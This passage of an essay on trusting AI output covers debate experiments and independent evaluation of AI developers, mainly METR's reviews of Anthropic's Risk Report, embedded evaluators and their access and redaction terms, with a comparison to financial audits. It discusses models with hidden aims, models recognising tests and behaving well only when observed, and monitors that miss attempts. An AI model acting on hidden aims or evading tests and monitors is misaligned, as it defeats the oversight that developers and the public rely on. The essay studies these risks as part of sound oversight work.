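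Apart from the training studies, most of the experiments test whether a judge reaches a better verdict after reading a debate. Kenton and colleagues ask whether training a solver on thousands of such verdicts makes it better, and Wells and colleagues report a case in which the solver improved while the verdicts got worse. A poor score for judges in a single debate therefore doesn't rule out debate as a training method, and a good score doesn't show that the judge would stay accurate against debaters trained to beat it.

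None of these experiments covers tax, law or medicine, or uses professionals as judges of work in their own field. Each of Carro and colleagues' questions depended on a single fact, and the researchers wrote the answers themselves without having specialists check them. The training experiments used maths and programming because those have answer keys. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without answer keys, where a plausible argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. None of the experiments had people judge debaters that had been trained at length to beat human judges.

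The accounting firm could run a modest test on its own work by asking three groups of laymen to judge memoranda on past trusts, some with a missed exception. One group would judge with a debate, one with a single critique, and one with the memorandum alone. The firm should also record how often the laymen would have been right by simply believing the AI. If debate raised accuracy from 50% to 58%, the firm would need about 600 judgements in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 15 minutes per judgement, the test would take 450 hours of laymen's time, and a tax lawyer would first have to establish which memoranda were wrong.

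## Evaluation by independent outsiders

Trustees who need one tax memorandum a year can't run experiments on the AI system that writes it, but others can test it for them. Independent evaluation is the assessment of an AI system by a body that neither built it nor answers to the company that did. Suppose a tax lawyer spends 375 hours scoring the system on 125 past memoranda and publishes the result. If 10,000 trusts use the system, the evaluation takes a little over two minutes of expert time per trust, compared with the three hours a lawyer needs to read one memorandum.

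Such an evaluation checks the system and its maker instead of each answer. It still takes expertise, as premise 3 of the pessimistic argument holds, but the expert can be someone the trustees never meet. The trustees learn less than they would if a lawyer read their memorandum, because they can't tell from a 1% error rate whether their memorandum is wrong.

The evaluations that leading AI companies invite mostly concern safety, not tax, so they wouldn't help the trustees with foreign beneficiaries. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes them as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. They are still the best-documented attempts to let the public rely on someone else's check.

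### Independence, competence and access

An evaluator must be free to report bad news, able to recognise it, and in a position to see it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) covers the first two requirements under independence and expertise. For example, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company, and they should know how a test can go wrong, such as when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims.

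A company's own safety staff have the knowledge and can see everything, but the company pays them. A professor of tax law may be independent and know the subject but cannot find out which version of a model wrote a memorandum. The certifier in the breast implant scandal was independent of the manufacturer but saw only what the manufacturer showed it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

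Anthropic researchers produced some evidence on how access affects what evaluators find in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Only one team had such limited access, so the difference could also be due to skill or luck.

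Access and expertise can both make an evaluator less independent. The company grants the access and can usually withdraw it, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company. People who know how frontier models fail have often learned it at the companies that build them, or alongside people who work there.

### From the company's claim to a published verdict

An evaluation of this kind has five steps:

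1. The company makes a claim, such as "the risk from this model is low".
2. The company and the evaluator agree on what the evaluator may see, and for how long.
3. The evaluator runs tests, reads documents or interviews staff.
4. The evaluator decides whether the claim is true and, separately, whether the company's evidence supports it.
5. The company reads the evaluator's text before publication. Depending on the terms, it may ask for corrections, remove passages, delay the text or stop it.

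METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, completed such a review in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

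Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides this claim into eight separate claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. A third is that if such misalignment did exist, something would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reviewer can therefore accept the overall conclusion and still reject part of the argument for it.

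METR's reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic withheld from the public version. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They could find weak arguments, but they had no way of knowing whether Anthropic had left something out of both versions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will no longer hold if models become capable enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 1% chance that it can carry them out, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If monitoring would actually miss 80% of attempts, the risk is still only 0.08%. But for a later model with a 50% chance of being able to carry out its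 aims, the risk would be 2.5% if monitoring missed 50% of attempts and 4% if it missed 80%.

The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. One reason for doubt, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Suppose one model in ten has harmful aims and the tests expose 90% of those. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If harmful models usually recognise the tests and behave well, and only 20% are exposed, that chance is about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%.

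Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and clarified some points, but did not change its conclusions.

### What a reader without access could conclude

A reader with only the public version of the Risk Report could have followed the eight claims and noticed the weaknesses that Anthropic admits, which would have been enough to doubt that the report ruled out misalignment. But the same reader would probably have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring, because the withheld examples led METR to judge it weaker than the public evidence suggested. Since the review came out, readers have known that the monitoring is weaker than it looked, but they still can't tell how much weaker because they haven't seen the examples.

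The two versions also differed in a way that mattered on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. Publicly, Anthropic reported a large speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence would have been as accurate for a factor of 1.3 as it was for 1.97.

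METR, which had seen much more internal data by then, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No outsider could have reached that judgement with confidence from the public text.

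An evaluator with access can also find plain mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that its models could not automate research, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all given the same answer, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence). In its summary of the review, METR (2026) reports that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

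Even a thorough evaluation can leave the public with little evidence to examine. A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October and interviewed its staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to tell readers that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted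 evidence.

### Working inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

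In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun with a team from METR. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research published its own description of the work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

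| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they examine | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access similar to that of its own risk teams | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
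| What the company can do to the text | Redact material in predefined categories, but not veto findings | Redact confidential information and request a delay | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the more generous, but Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into a category it can redact. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights. At OpenAI, each assessor works within an agreed scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and points out that OpenAI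 started it voluntarily.

Apollo Research insisted on being able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Doing so does not require revealing the developer's secrets. It matters to readers because, if Apollo could not examine some part of the training process, it can tell them so, and they won't assume it checked that part and found no problems.

The terms of an evaluation can differ even when the evaluator and the company are the same. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of October 20. For the assessment of November 5, it could redact any non-public information. On November 9, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had been free to edit that summary before METR approved the final text. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the terms vary,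 readers need the note on independence, which METR puts at the top, to judge how independent an evaluation was.

### Voluntary pledges and what a law could add

All these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes reported that the science committee of the US House of Representatives met people from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face on September 15 at a briefing on incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems.

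A law could give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw and a salary that doesn't depend on the company. But it wouldn't supply the competence, because the government would have to compete with the companies it inspects for the same small group of people. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could help fund embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence.

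### The comparison with a financial audit

METR's review of the Risk Report resembles a financial audit, since Anthropic made the claims and METR judged whether the evidence supported them. In an audit, a company's managers state what it earned and owns, and an outside auditor checks enough of the records to say whether investors can rely on the statement. The auditor doesn't redo the bookkeeping, and the investors don't need to know accounting.

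Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them, and lawmakers have had decades to work on this problem. Under American rules for listed companies, directors who are independent of the managers choose the auditor, and the partner in charge must hand the audit over to another partner after five years. A company that changes its auditor must announce the change and disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor. This last rule would suit AI evaluators well. A company that ended an evaluator's access would have to say so publicly, and the evaluator could add its own account of why.

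The comparison is weaker for what auditors and AI evaluators check. Accounting standards define what counts as a misstatement, but there is no agreed standard for "low risk of catastrophe". An auditor can ask the bank how much money is in an account, whereas an AI evaluator has few outside sources because most of the evidence belongs to the AI company. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, while the figures in a ledger stay the same during an audit. Accounts mostly describe the past year, but a risk report has to predict what a model will do.

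Audits can fail even with these advantages. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted, in June 2020, that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

An evaluation of the tax system would be closer to an audit than METR's work is. The evaluator could use trusts whose tax the authority has already settled, and keep those cases secret so that the developer couldn't train the system on them. The count of errors would then show how often the system is wrong, at least for trusts like the ones in the sample.

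### Objections to relying on evaluators

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also works for OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect its verdicts on both companies.

A small team can check a random sample, as a buyer does with a shipment of bolts. If 1% of a company's AI agents run without monitoring, an evaluator who checks 300 agents at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is unmonitored. But the evaluator has to draw the sample from a complete list of agents, and the company supplies that list. Sampling is also unlikely to find something that has happened only once or twice.

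Gyges mainly questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses payment but accepts free use of the models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, and adds that a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

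None of this shows that METR softened a verdict, and it has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. It wrote "far from adequate" in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. This is some evidence of independence, but METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A harder test of that independence will be concluding that the risk is high and that Anthropic should stop using a valuable model. Gyges is right that nothing in the current arrangement would oblige Anthropic to act on such a verdict.

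Evaluators also use AI in their own work. METR used most of the free computing it got from Anthropic to analyse data, so it may have relied on Anthropic's models to help judge Anthropic. The Risk Report includes a section by Claude reviewing the risk assessment. A model used this way could misread evidence in the same way as the model being evaluated, since even models from different companies share many errors. Evaluators can limit the problem by having people rerun the important calculations and read some of the original records. They could also repeat the analysis with another developer's model, though this gives less protection than checks by people.

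The model may also have changed by the time the results are published. METR's review of the July models came out about three months later. Its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot. Solaiman points out that agents combine a model with other software, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A test of the model alone may therefore miss what the agent can do.

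Evaluators who work inside the company can follow a model as it changes and examine procedures that outlast any one version. They could also state when a verdict expires. For example, METR might say that its agreement holds only until a model passes a certain level on a capability test, since limited capabilities were its main reason for agreeing. Setting such a limit requires being able to measure those capabilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

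### Who checks the evaluators

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect auditors' work. AI evaluators have no such board, and one would first need a way to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

One way to test evaluators is to give them cases with known answers. A developer could train ten models, give three of them a hidden harmful aim, and ask each evaluator to identify the three. An evaluator who suspects everything would wrongly flag the seven sound models. The experiment with the four teams was a small version of this. Such a test would measure how well evaluators find flaws that people thought to plant, which may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

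Another way is to have two evaluators judge the same claim without seeing each other's work. OpenAI's four assessors don't do much of this, because the pilots have different scopes. If Apollo Research misses something during training, Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests probably won't reveal it. Evaluators can also build a record by making predictions that others can later score. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, with a stated range, is specific enough that other researchers could check it if the redacted data ever become public.

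Most people will never read a risk report or a review of one, but anyone can understand a letter grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies this way. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Grades also give the companies a reason to compete. But a good grade may mean only that a company is safer than its rivals, and METR's view that Anthropic had not ruled out misalignment would be hard to convey in a letter grade.

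Goldman advises novices who can't follow experts' arguments to look at the experts' interests and track records. This works better with outside evaluators than with two chatbots. A layman can find out who paid for an evaluation, whether the company could have stopped it, and whether the evaluator has ever published something the company disliked. The trustees could ask the seller of their tax system who tested it, which version was tested, and how many of the test cases involved beneficiaries abroad. They don't need to know tax law to notice if the seller can't answer.
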